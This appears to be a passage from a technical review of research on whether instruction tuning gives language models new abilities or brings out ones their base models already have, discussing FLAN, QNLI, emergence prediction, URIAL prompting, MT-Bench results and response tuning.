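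The paper also remarks that language models fail at some problems that young children can solve. This has happened on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend, though the results there are mixed. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, note that models often match people on stories about characters' beliefs but fail after simple changes to the stories. They therefore had models and people play repeated games against a computer opponent, in which winning depends on anticipating the opponent's choices. In a game between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect, GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than the humans, adjusting its strategy to more and less sophisticated opponents. Failures on altered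 stories are a reason to doubt that the models reason as people do, but they no longer support a general claim that the models cannot reason about an opponent.

Even a model that could only extend patterns from its training data could do serious harm, since the web contains harmful knowledge and many dangerous tasks require competence more than originality. The study has a more modest implication for risk. If light instruction tuning rarely gives a model abilities on tasks unrelated to the tuning data, developers can learn a good deal about a future tuned model by first testing its base model with examples in the prompt, and are less likely to find a wholly unexpected skill after tuning. The results for Llama-2 13B support this for ordinary language tasks, but on MNLI a developer using this test would have predicted a score of about 42%, while the tuned model scored 74%.

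## Tasks at chance before tuning and above it afterwards

If tuning only makes existing abilities easier to use, a base model with good examples in its prompt should have some success at any task its tuned version can do. A task would count against this view if the tuned model did well on it but the base model, even with examples, did no better than guessing. Researchers have found several such tasks, but the strength of this evidence depends on how hard they tried to get correct answers from the base model.

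### Practice on other kinds of task

Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters of tasks, so they had to tune a separate version of FLAN for each cluster they tested. Some earlier researchers had counted a dataset as unseen even if only that dataset was missing from the training data, so a model could be trained on one entailment dataset and tested on another.

Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN outperformed GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger (175 billion weights to FLAN's 137 billion). On ten datasets, FLAN also beat GPT-3 when only GPT-3 was given worked examples, with large leads on the entailment tests ANLI and RTE. For these counts, the team used the instruction wording that had scored best on separate development data. Few-shot GPT-3 stayed ahead on most of the translation tests.

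GPT-3 is not FLAN's base model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning. Google made FLAN by tuning a base model called LaMDA-PT. On sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and writing sentences from structured data, FLAN with a plain request generally did at least as well as LaMDA-PT did with examples. FLAN had a small advantage, because its prompts for classification tasks listed the possible answers and LaMDA-PT had only GPT-3's prompts. Practice at other kinds of task can evidently help as much as a few examples of the task itself. But these comparisons only show which model scored higher, and a few-shot base model can score lower than a tuned one and still be above chance.

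Two further experiments help show what FLAN learned. In one, the team held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and general-knowledge questions, and tuned the model on one to seven of the other task clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with almost every added cluster and was still rising at seven. In the other, they trained two versions on the same inputs and outputs, one without instructions and one with the dataset's name in their place. Both did substantially worse on held-out tasks, which means that much of FLAN's benefit came from practice at reading instructions.

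Instruction tuning substantially raised scores on held-out tasks for the two largest of five models, with 68 and 137 billion weights, but lowered them for the three smaller ones, with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tuning tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, whereas a large model has capacity left to learn to follow instructions in general.

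More recent small models have done better. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned Llama-2 7B on tasks other than entailment, and its accuracy on MNLI, an entailment test, rose from 31.5% to 44.7% without examples in the prompt. With examples, the base model got 41.8%. Better pretraining may have given the newer model more abilities for tuning to bring out, though the two groups used different tuning data and tests.

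### QNLI and the tuning mix

The best counterexample in the 90-model study is QNLI, a task in which models judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. One item pairs the question "How did Luther express the destruction?" with a sentence about Luther's sympathy for the peasants' grievances, and the correct answer is no.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned four versions of FLAN from Llama-2 13B to see how the choice of tuning tasks affects QNLI and MNLI. The first version trained only on generation tasks, such as translation. The second trained on every cluster except entailment, and the other two added either MNLI or QNLI to that mix. These are the average scores in per cent over three random seeds, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

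| Model | QNLI (chance 50) | MNLI matched (chance 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 51.5 (51.4–51.7) | 41.5 (41.3–41.7) |
| Tuned on generation tasks only | 54.3 (49.5–57.3) | 37.6 (35.0–42.6) |
| Tuned on all clusters except entailment | 66.3 (60.4–69.4) | 51.2 (48.1–53.2) |
| The same, with MNLI added | 68.0 (66.5–69.5) | 64.8 (64.0–65.3) |
| The same, with QNLI added | 74.4 (73.7–75.0) | 56.5 (54.1–60.1) |

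Like MNLI, QNLI has 2,500 questions here, so scores from guessing would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The few-shot base model's score is therefore consistent with guessing, while even the worst run of the model tuned without entailment data was more than ten standard deviations above 50%. The MNLI result is less striking because the few-shot base model already beats chance, but the tuned model still scores about ten points higher.

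The study's claim that tuned models solve nothing their base models cannot is about the six tasks outside the tuning clusters, most of which come from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests. The claim does not hold for instruction tuning in general, because by the study's own definition of solvability, this base model could not solve QNLI with the examples it was given but could after tuning. Practice on QNLI or closely related tasks cannot explain the whole difference, since the model scored 66% even when tuned without any entailment data. Tuning can therefore extend a model's abilities to a cluster of tasks it never practised.

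That cluster was slightly less isolated than in the original FLAN experiment. Wei and colleagues also held out the paraphrase datasets, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe removing only the entailment cluster. Their mix also included BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions have much the same form as QNLI's.

The authors say that the trend across the four mixes is not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small number of target tasks. This qualifies the general claim that models do better when the tuning tasks are closer to the target. It does not make the QNLI result uncertain, because that result is based on 2,500 questions.

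The result also appeared in the other two base models, with one run each. After tuning on everything except entailment, Llama-2 7B scored 59.4% on QNLI, compared with 52.3% for the base model with in-context examples, and Mistral 7B scored 60.4%, compared with 50.8%. The gain was much weaker for SampleGen, which averaged 54.2% when its tuning data contained no entailment tasks and 69.2% when the data included QNLI. The gain therefore depended on the tuning method as well as the tuning tasks.

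FLAN's accuracy on QNLI rose by 12 points when its training data went from generation tasks alone to all clusters except entailment. This was the largest gain, and it came when the data first included tasks that require choosing between listed answers, such as yes and no. Practice at entailment seems to have made little difference. Adding MNLI, a large entailment dataset, contributed less than 2 more points, which is well within the variation between runs. In the study's main experiment, FLAN trained on both MNLI and SNLI and still averaged only 61.7% on QNLI.

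So the base model may have lacked the habit of answering such questions more than the ability to relate a sentence to a question. Its results on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, support this explanation. QNLI takes its questions from SQuAD. With examples in the prompt, the 13B base model scored 79 on SQuAD, measured by words in common with the correct answer, while FLAN scored 70. A model that finds answers this well plausibly has much of what it needs to tell whether a sentence contains one. The inference isn't certain, because every passage in the original SQuAD contains an answer, so a model can pick out the most likely phrase without judging whether the passage answers the question.

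### Fine-tuning models that are still at chance

QNLI is one task, and the study used small tuning sets. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern on several well-known tests by fine-tuning on one task at a time (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). On some tests, few-shot scores stay at chance as models grow or train for longer, and then begin to rise, which researchers call emergence. The team wanted to forecast the abilities of future models by predicting where this rise would begin, using only models that were still at chance.

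They worked with OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama models, in versions with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. For each version they took checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining and recorded the pretraining loss L, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They then described the test score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which improvement begins and A is the rate of improvement after that. A model whose loss is above E scores B. If E rises, a weaker model can leave chance.

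The four tests were MMLU (four-option exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K in its usual form, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). With five to seven examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints remained at or very near chance on all four. Fine-tuning on the task raised E on every test, so that checkpoints previously at chance began to score above it. More fine-tuning data raised E further. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the complete training set lifted even the earliest checkpoint tested above chance.

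Some of the improvement in such experiments is trivial. On GSM8K, a model can score 2.6% by always giving the most common answer in the training data. Snell and colleagues allowed for this with a separate term in their equation that raises the floor B after fine-tuning. The shift in E is a different effect, a change in where scores start to climb as pretraining improves.

They also found a regular relationship between E and the number of fine-tuning examples D:

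E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted separately for each test. To predict when few-shot prompting would begin to work, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt. For MMLU this gave a loss of 1.855, and the larger models actually left chance at 1.814. For CommonsenseQA the prediction was 1.830 and the true value 1.827. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true value. With fewer checkpoints, the team could still predict emergence on MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed, but only about half on the other two tests.

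This regularity is some evidence for elicitation. If fine-tuning built a separate skill, there would be no particular reason to expect its effect to predict when a better base model will succeed from a prompt. The regularity is easier to explain if fine-tuning and prompting both draw on something that develops gradually in pretraining and takes more examples to use while it is weak. The evidence is limited, though, because the predictions hardly changed when the team set D to other small values, so they do not establish that five examples in a prompt are equivalent to fine-tuning on five.

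The same shift appeared with larger models on APPS, a much harder test that requires writing complete computer programs. With two examples in the prompt, Llama-2 7B and 13B each solved 0.04% of the problems on the first attempt, and the 70B model solved 0.16%. With fine-tuning, improvement again began in weaker models than with prompting alone. Snell and colleagues predicted from these runs that prompting alone would begin to work at around 325 billion parameters, but no Llama-2 model of that size exists to test this.

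An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to testing whether a better prompt could have had the same effect. On MMLU, giving the models five examples instead of none did not meaningfully change where improvement began, and neither did prefix tuning. Prefix tuning keeps the weights fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors, eight in this experiment, that the model processes before the prompt. This makes it a search over prompts that need not consist of real words. The trained prefix helped models that were already above chance, but not the weaker ones.

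Fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA shifted the start of improvement about as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA restricts how far fine-tuning can alter each matrix of weights. In rank 1, the most restricted form, the change to a matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, training then sets 6,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

Snell and colleagues conclude that updating the weights may be necessary, but note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might work better than five. They had trouble training longer prefixes, so it is unclear whether a better-trained one would have worked. They also say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way inside the model or brings out abilities it already has. The success of rank-1 LoRA fits the second explanation better, since such a restricted change seems more likely to redirect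 existing computation than to build a new skill. This is only a plausibility argument, because a small change in the right place can have large effects.

### How much of the failure is the format

MMLU is a doubtful example of a missing ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, with five worked examples for each benchmark. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

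The team suspected that the newer models had been trained on tasks like these during pretraining, since some developers had begun to include instruction data at that stage. They therefore fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models often started at chance and gained ten points or more, while newer ones improved much less, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. Pythia, a family of older open models, had been at chance on both tests at every size, but after fine-tuning its scores followed the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

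Fine-tuning also allowed smaller models to score above chance. The team estimated pretraining computation as six operations per weight for each training token. Among the older models, MMLU scores before fine-tuning began to rise at around 10²² operations, roughly the amount used for the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at around 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a seventeenth as much, which is the amount used for the 410-million-weight version.

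When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of MMLU, newer models no longer had a significant advantage over older ones, and scores rose more smoothly with computation. MMLU normally lists four answers with letters, and the model has to name one. In the new cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The earlier figures alone therefore don't show that fine-tuning gave small models an ability to answer exam questions.

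The team also tried the reverse change on ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Both normally use the cloze format, and older and newer models did about equally well on them. When the team rewrote both tests with lettered options, the newer models pulled well ahead. The older models had the same knowledge of science in both versions, but they were bad at choosing from a lettered list until fine-tuning taught them to do it. Fine-tuning therefore elicited knowledge they already had, even though it took thousands of examples and the few-shot score had been at chance.

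*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) helps to explain why QNLI's yes-or-no form might be hard for a base model. It reports when a model became able to retrieve individual facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete a sentence or fill in a blank after 70,000 training steps, answer an open question after 85,000 and handle multiple choice after 99,000. It became able to verify a statement only in the third stage of pretraining. A base model tested on verification before then could easily have failed on facts it could retrieve in other formats.

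However, learning a format did not make every known fact available in it. Of the facts the model could already retrieve in another format, 65% became available for verification by the expected point in training, but only 32% did for sentence completion. If tuning connects a particular fact or skill to a new format, it is doing something more specific than teaching the model to say yes or no.

The format explanation is also less convincing for GSM8K. Snell and colleagues put six fully worked solutions in the prompt, which left much less about the format for fine-tuning to teach, yet their smaller models still got almost nothing right. The 600,000 problems in the other study could have taught methods of calculation as well as how to set them out. GSM8K is therefore a better candidate than MMLU for an added skill, but this remains unproven because neither experiment separates learning the methods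 from learning the format.

### A stronger test of the base model

A few-shot score comes from one prompt or a handful. It can change with the number of examples, their order, the wording around them and how researchers read the answer. Eight examples can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and a model may favour the label of the last example. A score at chance therefore shows only that the prompts tested failed. Many different kinds of prompt would have to fail to suggest that none would work.

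The 90-model study shows signs of this problem. Mistral 7B's few-shot score on QNLI is 54.7% in the main results but 50.8% in the results for the tuning mixes, although both used the same random seed and examples from QNLI. The first score is nearly five standard deviations above chance, and the second is less than one. When the examples apparently came from the tuning tasks instead, the same base model scored between 53.4% and 56.7%. The top score is only about 4 points below the 60.4% that Mistral reached after tuning without entailment data, although the text Mistral tends to add to its answers may have lowered the tuned score.

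Llama-2 13B fails more consistently. Its few-shot score on QNLI stayed between 50% and 52% with real examples from the task, and replacing the usual labels with neutral ones made no difference. But this model too did slightly better, scoring 54.5% and 53.5% in two of three runs, when given examples written by the SampleGen model trained on QNLI. By the strict definition, then, the base model could solve QNLI with the right prompt. In practice, 54.5% is close to useless, and the tuned model's score of 66.3% is about 12 points higher, a gap that still needs an explanation.

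Part of that difference could come from a constant preference for one answer. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when the sentence answers the question and 0.6 when it doesn't. It will choose "yes" every time and score about 50%, but counting only probabilities above 0.65 as "yes" would raise its accuracy to 100%. Something like this may have happened when the prompt contained no examples, since Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and two of the three 13B runs all scored exactly 50.56% on QNLI, as they would if they had given the same answer to every question.

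Adjusting the threshold is not always enough. Snell et al. and Dominguez-Olmedo et al. both replaced accuracy on MMLU with measures based on answer probabilities, but weaker models still showed no improvement until the point where accuracy begins to rise. The lettered format had hidden more of their knowledge than a fixed preference for one letter would. A fair test of a base model therefore has to vary how the question is asked as well as how the answer is scored.

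For QNLI, the deciding control would start by giving the base model as many solved QNLI items as the tuned model trained on. Llama-2 can read only 4,096 tokens, or about 50 items of 80 tokens each, so the experiment needs a base model that accepts much longer prompts and a newly tuned version of that model. Researchers would try several example orders and prompt wordings, including one that requires the model to answer the question from the sentence first. They would choose the best prompt and threshold on one set of questions and report the score on another. The tuned model should get the same examples and choice of prompts, so that neither model benefits from a more careful search.

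If the base model then scored close to the tuned model's 74%, its original score would have been a weak baseline. If it stayed near 51%, prompting would have failed despite a thorough test, and the case that tuning added a capability would be much stronger.

A second control could test whether the format was the obstacle. Researchers could tune the base model on yes-or-no questions unrelated to language understanding, such as whether a number is even, so that it learns only to choose between two answers, and then test it on QNLI. A rise from 51% to around 66% would mean that the tuning on other clusters had mostly taught the answer format. If the score stayed at chance, the content of those other tasks must have mattered, and researchers could remove one cluster at a time to find out which ones were responsible.

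## Following instructions after a few examples in the prompt

Researchers can compare a score on QNLI or MMLU with chance because every question has a fixed answer. Users often ask tuned models for more open-ended help, such as planning a trip or explaining a technical term. If a suitable prompt were enough to make a base model respond to these requests like an assistant, the ability to follow instructions would have to come from pretraining, and tuning would mainly save users from having to write the prompt.

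### From a thousand examples to three

Zhou and colleagues first showed how little tuning data a strong base model needs. They tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. Of these examples, 400 were questions and answers from the Stack Exchange network of sites, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were pieces of fiction from Reddit and 50 came from an existing instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

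Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a model the team had tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 25 excellent, 19 acceptable, and six as failing to do what the prompt asked.

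The percentages slightly overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favour. A bigger limitation is that the five models it was compared with did not include the untuned Llama. The study showed that 1,000 examples can be enough, but it did not show that a base model needs any tuning.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, prompted base models instead of tuning them. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. These contain a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and three questions with carefully styled answers. One question asks for common types of renewable energy, and its answer opens warmly, gives a numbered list and ends with a short summary. Another asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive suggestions.

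The team tested URIAL on 1,000 requests. OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Llama-2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while Meta's tuned version averaged 4.47. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2 70B.

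Plain examples had already given Llama-2 the question-and-answer format, so the rise from 3.18 to 4.33 came mostly from the styling and the rules. Some of that rise reflects the grading, which rewarded engaging, well-organised answers like those in the prompt. Scores also had little room to rise further, since even GPT-4 averaged only 4.8. Lin and colleagues found that open models, with or without URIAL, were weak at coding and mathematics, and say tuning may still be necessary for such tasks.

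### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Lin and colleagues got the idea for URIAL by comparing base and tuned models. They had a tuned model answer a request, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

Llama-2 7B and its chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. In the three pairs of models that the team examined, only 5 to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these tokens conveyed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer, and they usually agreed on names and facts. In one example, the base model could correctly name the Chihuahua once the answer had begun "Thank you for asking! The".

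High agreement between the base and tuned models is weaker evidence than it appears. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare it to a weak chess program that chooses the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, where finding the other 5% of moves could still be very hard. In a 200-token answer, agreement at 77.7% of positions leaves about 45 where the base model would have chosen a different token, and a single wrong operation can make a calculation incorrect.

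At each step, the base model also received the tuned model's preceding words. It never had to choose how to begin or recover from its own mistakes, and in a mathematics problem those words would have given it the method. URIAL is the better test because the base model writes the whole answer itself.

### Second turns and newer models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave URIAL a harder test. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the scores for base models with URIAL and for the official tuned models without it:

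| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

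Llama-2-70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues used to develop their method, almost matches its tuned version. The newer models fall well behind theirs on average, mostly because of the second turn. GPT-4's base model trails by 1 point on the first turn and 4 on the second, and Llama-3-70B trails by 1.25 and 3.42 points.

Much of the second-turn gap comes from the prompt. URIAL contains only single exchanges, so it gives the model no example of a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original prompt and added three new two-turn examples, with a label to separate the two groups, the score reached 6.71. This closed more than half of the gap between the original score and the tuned model's 7.73. Similarly, LIMA became much better at dialogue after Zhou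 and colleagues added just 30 conversations to its training data.

The first-turn gap is harder to dismiss. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the base model's score with URIAL rose by only 0.1 points, while the officially tuned model's score rose by 1.59. Meta may have improved its post-training, or a prompt written for older models may suit newer ones less well. Zhao and colleagues consider the second explanation possible because the best examples for one base model did not reliably help another.

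The comparison between URIAL and the official tuned models is also unequal. Developers train the tuned models on far more than three examples, and models such as Llama-2-Chat also had preference training, so their lead over URIAL does not come from instruction tuning alone.

### How the settings for choosing words affect the score

A language model only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, chooses the next token from them. One of its settings is the temperature T. If the network gives token w the raw score z_w, the probability of choosing it is

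p(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T).

At T = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, and a repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

Decoding settings matter more for a base model because it puts some probability on continuations that are not answers. Suppose that at every step a base model gives a total probability of 1% to tokens that would derail its answer. Over 200 tokens, sampling at T = 1 would derail it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Greedy decoding would never choose those tokens as long as a sensible one ranked first. If tuning cut the 1% to 0.05%, sampling at T = 1 would derail the answer only about 10% of the time.

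Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.15, which differs from MT-Bench's usual settings. Zhao and colleagues tried the same settings on Mistral-7B-v0.2 without any examples, and it scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. Most of the improvement that had seemed to come from the prompt therefore appeared without it. The official tuned model scored about equally well at every setting they tried. Comparing a tuned model with a base model sampled at a high temperature would therefore overstate the effect of tuning, because changing the base model's settings can provide most of the same improvement.

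The prompt still made a large difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's, correcting for length. With no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons. One example from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 requests and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, raised this to 12.0%, and ten raised it to 14.9%. With greedy decoding, the base model gave respectable answers on MT-Bench, but its answers rarely beat GPT-4-Turbo's.

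### What the examples contribute

An example in the prompt contains a question, an answer and the relation between them. Zhao and colleagues changed each part to find out what the model used. They began with URIAL's three examples and then added three more that they had selected for good results. These are the first-turn MT-Bench scores:

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three examples | Llama-3.1-8B, three examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six examples | Llama-3.1-8B, six examples |
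|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from another category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

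With three examples, answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs, so the base model evidently did not need to be shown how an answer relates to a question. With six examples, correct pairs had a clear advantage (0.83 points for Llama-3.1-8B), so showing the relation did help when the examples were good and numerous enough.

Pairing the example answers with the wrong questions hurt performance much more than leaving the questions out. When each answer was moved to the next question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. The model seems to have learned from the mismatch that answers need not fit their questions, because if it had taken only the style from its examples, it would have done about as well as with answers alone. Earlier research had found that random labels do little harm in classification tasks, but there the set of possible labels already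 conveys much of the task, and an open request has no such set.

### More examples, in the prompt or in training

More examples might bring a base model level with its tuned version when three do not. Zhao and colleagues added random SkillMix examples to the prompt, up to about 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts a longer prompt. First-turn scores rose at first but levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and on Llama-3.1-8B they fell slightly beyond 100.

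Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding many. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81, which reduced its gap to the official tuned model from 1.32 points to 0.46. These figures overstate the improvement because the search chose examples by their scores on the same 80 questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search did not use, the six-example prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

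A fairer way to compare prompting with tuning is to give the base model the same examples as a prompt and as training data. Zhao and colleagues did this with 3 to 250 SkillMix examples, where they fit in the prompt, and extended the tuning to all 4,000. Neither method involved preference training. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods' first-turn scores were almost identical up to 50 examples, after which only tuning raised them further. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher from 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the score that prompting reached with 20 to 30.

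A few dozen examples in the prompt did as much for Llama-3.1-8B as thousands did in training, which is strong evidence that the base model can already follow ordinary single-turn instructions. The later gains from tuning Mistral-7B-v0.2 are more ambiguous. They may reflect something learned from the extra data, or a prompt may be a poor way to use hundreds of examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can infer the style from a prompt but that the signal is too weak for it to benefit from many more examples.

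The two methods differed more clearly on the second turns. Training on more examples raised the score, while putting more examples in the prompt lowered it, eventually below that of the base model with no examples. The tuned model got better at follow-up questions even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges. The simplest explanation is that the base model already had some competence at dialogue, and that tuning made it easier to use while a prompt full of single exchanges suppressed it.

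Zhao and colleagues also gave the URIAL prompt to a tuned model, a control that the 90-model study lacked. The prompt lowered the score of the official tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. On the first turn, the tuned model still scored about 0.6 points higher than the base model did with the same prompt, but its tuning had used much more data than the prompt contained.

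### Training on answers without questions

Answers alone are nearly sufficient to teach instruction following in training, as they were in a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses after deleting every instruction. This method, called response tuning, can teach the model p(y), the probability of a response y in general, but gives it no information about p(y | x), the probability of y given an instruction x.

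An automatic judge nevertheless preferred the response-tuned model to a fully instruction-tuned one in 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model won only 2.4%. Results were similar for another base model, OLMo-7B, at 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo is useful here because its developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pretraining, whereas Meta had not ruled out having done so for Llama-2.

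The researchers explain this by distinguishing two ways a base model could fail. It might not rank the right answer to a request above wrong ones, or it might rank them correctly but give them all a lower probability than some other kind of text. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a probability of 10^−40, a biography 10^−55 and a list of further requests 10^−10. It will write more requests, though it correctly ranks the recipe above the biography. If response tuning made both answers 10^35 times more likely, the recipe would become the most likely of the three, even though the tuning would have taught the model nothing about which answer fits the request.

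Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and tested whether a model, given one of them, assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response for the other instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would succeed half the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B succeeded 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, tuning did not improve the models' ability to match responses to instructions, though this is easier than telling a good response from a poor one to the same instruction.

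An, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, obtained similar results with four newer base models and three sets of responses. Human evaluators accepted 84% of the responses from their response-tuned Gemma-2 2B models and 90% of those from the 9B versions. When they removed the questions from URIAL's prompt, the base models scored about as well as with the full prompt, which agrees with the answers-only test by Zhao and colleagues.

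Their response-tuned models also learned to refuse many unsafe requests after the team added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. They needed more refusal examples than the instruction-tuned models did. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it, which gave some indication of what kind of request to refuse, but the models still had to recognise such requests when they received them.

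Response tuning, which leaves out the instructions, did worse when a request had several precise conditions. On InFoBench, which checks each condition separately, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 77% of them after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. One request asked for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas. Pairing instructions with responses therefore seems to make a model follow detailed requests more reliably.

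Hewitt and colleagues went further by removing most of the suitable responses from the training data. They tuned Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time and tested it on general requests. It won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model after training only on poems, 23.7% after mathematics problems and 16.9% after short Python programs. These models usually answered ordinary requests normally, though the one trained on mathematics tended to finish with four hash signs and a whole number, as its training examples did. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

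They then replaced training with three handwritten rules. The first made the end of the answer more likely as it grew longer, the second raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular words, and the third penalised repeated tokens. The program multiplied the probabilities from these rules by those of the base model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. With the rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Without the first, second or third rule it won 10.4%, 16.3% or 14.3%. None of the rules contains any information about recipes or travel, so whatever relevant content the answers had must have come from the base model.

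A win rate of 24% is far below 50%, and the rules worked partly because the researchers had adjusted them by hand on separate requests. The experiment shows that a small change can produce recognisable instruction following, but not that full instruction tuning makes only this kind of change.

### Comparing the models' internal states

Similar answers could come from different computations. In *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for similarities inside the network. In their main experiment, they took one example of sentiment analysis, such as a film review labelled "Positive", and either included it in the prompt or tuned Llama-2 7B on it. They then gave the model a new review and recorded the hidden state of the last input token, which is the list of numbers the network uses to calculate its next word.

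Over 30 runs, the hidden state after prompting and the one after tuning had a similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Both had almost zero similarity to the untouched model's hidden state. Duan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning changes the hidden states as tuning the model on the examples in the prompt would.

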